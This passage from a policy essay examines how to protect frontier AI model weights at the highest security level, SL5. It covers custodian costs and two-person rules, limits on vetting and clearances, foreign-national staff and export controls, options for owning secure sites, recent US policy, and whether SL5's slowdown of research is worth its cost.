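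At a small site, the custodians could cost more than three-quarters as much as the computers. If a site bought four racks of AI servers at $4 million each and employed ten custodians at $250,000 a year each, over five years it would spend $16 million on the racks and $12.5 million on the custodians, before the building, guards and electricity.

Two-person authorization works best when the two people cannot choose each other. Suppose a site has 50 custodians, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of being willing to steal the weights. The chance that at least two of them are willing is about 9 per cent, and the rule will not stop them if they can arrange to share a shift. If the site pairs people at random, the chance that both members of any given pair are willing is 1 in 10,000. The draft includes NIST's advice to consider rotating these duties for the same reason.

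A foreign agency that knows about the two-person rule may try to recruit two custodians, so their willingness to help would not be independent. It could also recruit one custodian and deceive the other, for example by having the accomplice present a theft as a routine transfer. The second person therefore has to understand the operation well enough to object, which a guard without technical training could not do.

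The rule also needs exceptions for emergencies. A lone employee who sees smoke should be able to cut the power, because that does not release the weights. Restarting the model can still require two people.

### What a private employer cannot find out

A lab can interview applicants and their references, search records it may lawfully use, and ask about debts and foreign ties, but it cannot search intelligence files. If the NSA has intercepted a message in which a foreign spy discusses recruiting an applicant, the lab's investigators will not find it.

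State law makes even lawful checks harder. In California, where most frontier labs have their headquarters, an employer that orders a background report from an outside investigator has to describe the inquiry in writing, get the applicant's written consent and let the applicant request a copy, as Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* explains. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that companies may therefore avoid checks for foreign influence. A foreign agency that had placed the applicant could use the report to learn what the investigators knew.

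The government could keep the sensitive findings and send the lab only a recommendation. Congress could also override the state procedures for a few defined jobs, which Just Security prefers to a broader exemption. But someone rejected on secret evidence cannot correct a mistake in it, and the lab cannot judge whether the evidence is reliable. A cleared reviewer who heard appeals would be a reasonable safeguard.

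Vetting and clearance are separate steps. RAND's annex on federal personnel vetting distinguishes between deciding whether someone is suitable for employment, eligible for a position of public trust, or eligible for a clearance or other sensitive post. The government could therefore vet a lab's custodians without giving them access to classified information. But the lab's security chief needs a clearance to hear a classified warning that a foreign agency is targeting the company.

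A lab cannot issue security clearances. A government agency or an approved contractor normally has to sponsor the employee, who must be a US citizen in nearly all cases. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that labs could get government help with vetting through classified contracts, information-sharing agreements or new legislation. Nevo cites nuclear regulation as a precedent for exceptions to employment law.

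### A workforce with many foreign nationals

About 70 per cent of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad, according to an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology that Just Security cites. The share of non-citizens must be lower, since the figure includes naturalised Americans and Americans who studied elsewhere. But restricting work on frontier models to citizens would still exclude many of the people who build them.

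The Commerce Department came close to imposing such a rule in June 2026. On 12 June it told Anthropic that giving any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5 would require an export licence, even if that person worked in the United States. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide and blocked its own foreign employees from using them. The department lifted the controls on 30 June after negotiations, but only for those two models.

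US export law treats showing controlled technology to a foreign person in America as an export to that person's country. Defence contractors and chip manufacturers have for decades used technology control plans, which set out who may see which technology, to comply with this rule. Just Security recommends that labs adopt similar plans, with vetting in proportion to access. Most staff would need only basic checks, people who test unreleased models would need more, and the few who can move weights or disable safeguards would need the most.

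A model complicates these plans because it can generate controlled information that was never in a file. A contractor can record who opened a missile drawing, but a lab would have to record prompts and answers to know whether a foreign employee had obtained equivalent information from the model. These logs would also need protection, especially those from tests of whether the model can help with weapons.

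Nationality is a poor guide to individual risk. A French researcher with no suspicious contacts may be a safer custodian than an American with large debts and a business in Shanghai. US rules for defence technology already allow companies in some cases to consider travel, continuing contacts and financial ties instead of excluding people by nationality. Chinese nationals remain a difficult case because US policy is to deny them licences for defence technical data. A lab might have to keep them out of certain weapons tests while letting them work on other parts of the model.

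Citizenship rules would do little harm at a government site that only runs finished models, because it needs perhaps a few dozen people from the lab. They would do far more harm to a lab that moved all its research into SL5 buildings, if the government made staff clearances a condition of its help. In protecting its current model, the lab might lose people who would have built the next one.

### Three ways to own a secure site

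A lab could own its site and get government help, or the government could own a site and let labs use it. The two could also share the cost of a site on federal land. In July 2025 the Energy Department chose four of its sites for private AI data centres, but being on federal land does not by itself make a data centre meet SL5.

| | Lab owns, government helps | Government owns, labs use it | Joint site on federal land |
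|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive to pay | Strong for protecting its own business, weak for wider harms | Strong for national security, but money depends on Congress | Shared, although each may wait for the other to pay |
| Access to intelligence | Whatever agencies agree to share | Best, because agencies already work there | Good if the contract provides for it |
| Speed | Probably fastest to build, slowest to obtain clearances | Slower procurement, faster access to cleared staff | Land is available, but negotiations may be long |
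| Who gains power | The lab | The government | Whoever the contract lets block the other |

A lab's own site makes the most sense for research, because its engineers need frequent access and the lab has the strongest interest in keeping them productive. The government could help by vetting custodians, sharing warnings and testing the defences. But an agency that does most of the vetting can stop the site from working by withdrawing that help, so the lab would need a contract that requires the agency to give written reasons and some notice before it withdraws.

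Nevo favours government ownership for full-scale sites, with private partners running them much as contractors run the national laboratories. The government can then pay for protection that benefits the public, and its intelligence agencies can guard the site directly. But if a lab moved its most valuable research into such a building, a dispute with the government could leave it without access to that research. The Pentagon's break with Anthropic gives labs good reason to take that risk seriously.

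For a secret network, though, government ownership seems the best choice. The government has to accredit the building anyway, and the users and documents are its own. The lab can keep other copies of the model, so losing access would not stop its research. The lab should still supply the weights in protected hardware and help inspect the machines.

A joint site would work best as a reserve. Neither side wants to pay for an expensive building that may stand half empty, but both would benefit from having one ready if a new model suddenly needed stronger protection. The contract should settle who can activate the site, who owns the servers, and how the lab gets its weights out if the partnership ends. Otherwise, disputes over control could take up the six months meant for activation.

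### US policy so far

The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (July 2025) put private companies at the centre of AI development and promised to remove regulation. It also briefly covered high-security data centres for military and intelligence use, recommending that the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and NIST develop technical standards with industry, and that agencies adopt more classified computing. NIST's 2026 draft on AI data centre security is at most a first step towards such standards.

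President Trump went further in an executive order on 2 June 2026. Under section 3, labs can voluntarily submit a model for evaluation. If officials designate it a "covered frontier model", the government gets access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners do. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* reports that earlier drafts set the period at 90 days. According to National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk*, the NSA's director controls the designation, which depends on a secret test of the model's hacking abilities.

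That test could miss models that need strong protection for other reasons, such as one that is unremarkable at hacking but very good at designing pathogens or automating AI research. The order also leaves open whether early access means using a model through the lab's online service or receiving its weights. Using the service requires no new government facility, but the weights would need secure storage from the first day, when they are most valuable to a thief.

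The order states that none of its provisions authorises compulsory licensing. But ten days later, the Commerce Department used export law to impose a licence requirement on Anthropic's two models. There is no public evidence that the department acted because of the voluntary framework, but a lab would have reason to consider the episode when deciding whether to cooperate.

A separate presidential memorandum, issued about a week before the letter to Anthropic, directed the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with willing companies to secure the most advanced models. The memorandum includes help with vetting, according to Just Security. It is the closest the government has come to supporting a lab-owned SL5 site.

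The White House finished the framework for testing models in August but did not publish it, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) asked which models it covered, who had access to it and whether it prevented labs from sharing models with foreign governments. Britain and NATO would need an answer to the last question before spending money on secure sites for American models.

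States can act too, and a duty to protect model weights takes effect in Illinois in January 2027. A state can penalise poor security, but it cannot grant federal clearances or order the NSA to share intelligence. State law is therefore more likely to make labs adopt ordinary good security practice than to bring them to SL5.

In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (30 November 2026), Feldman, Xiao and Dagher proposed a larger federal role, arguing that Washington must treat the labs' security as "a national security responsibility, not a private business decision." The externalities that Nevo describes support their argument, although the government could take on this responsibility without taking ownership. A president can direct agencies to vet staff or share warnings, but only Congress can appropriate tens of billions of dollars for new sites.

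### Whether SL5 is possible, and what it would cost a lab

There is good reason to doubt that anyone can build a system that keeps out the most capable states. Nevo says that no existing facility or security plan can both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against those states' highest-priority operations. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting, screening for hostile data and long-distance links can be made good enough. These admissions are stronger evidence than a sceptic's opinion because they come from people trying to make SL5 work.

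SL5 may still be possible at some kinds of site. A small site that only runs finished models can avoid long-distance links, use cleared government staff and limit what the model does after reading outside documents. The remaining doubts about chips and insiders are harder to avoid.

Partial security measures can make theft require far more resources, even if they don't make the site impenetrable. If they force a state to use one of the handful of top-level operations that RAND thinks it can run each year, the state has to give up another important target. RAND's estimate is based on expert judgement.

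The evidence for individual measures is uneven. Anyone can calculate how much a limit on outgoing data would slow a thief, provided that the hardware works and nobody carries out a drive. Published attacks on protected chips show what an attacker needs and where the protection fails. There are no comparable public figures on how many spies staff interviews and monitoring would stop at a lab.

The other objection is that SL5 would slow a lab so much that it lost its lead. Anthropic's revised safety policy of February 2026 reflects a similar fear. Semafor reported that the company dropped its pledge to pause development when it lacked adequate safeguards, and that it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The change is evidence that competition strongly affects a lab's choices, but it does not show how much SL5 would slow research.

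A rough calculation suggests when the objection is right. Suppose a lab is six months ahead of a foreign rival and a theft would wipe out that lead. If SL5 slows research by 20 per cent, the lab loses 2.4 months of progress in a year. Even if SL5 removed all risk of theft, the slowdown would be worthwhile only if the lab otherwise expected at least a 40 per cent chance of theft that year. If research slowed by half, the lab would lose its entire lead in a year even without a theft.

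This covers only the lab's lead, not what a hostile state might do with the model. It also treats SL5 as a single decision, but a lab can prepare without moving its research immediately. Nevo argues that preparing does not in itself slow AI progress. That is nearly right, but security engineers and special chips cost money that the lab could spend elsewhere. The case for waiting is therefore stronger for moving all research into SL5 buildings than for ordering the chips or building a prototype.

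The objection is even weaker for a government site, because running a finished model there does not slow the lab's researchers, who continue to work elsewhere. The government bears most of the burden through slower repairs, older models and limits on how much analysts can use them, and it can decide whether the protection is worth that.
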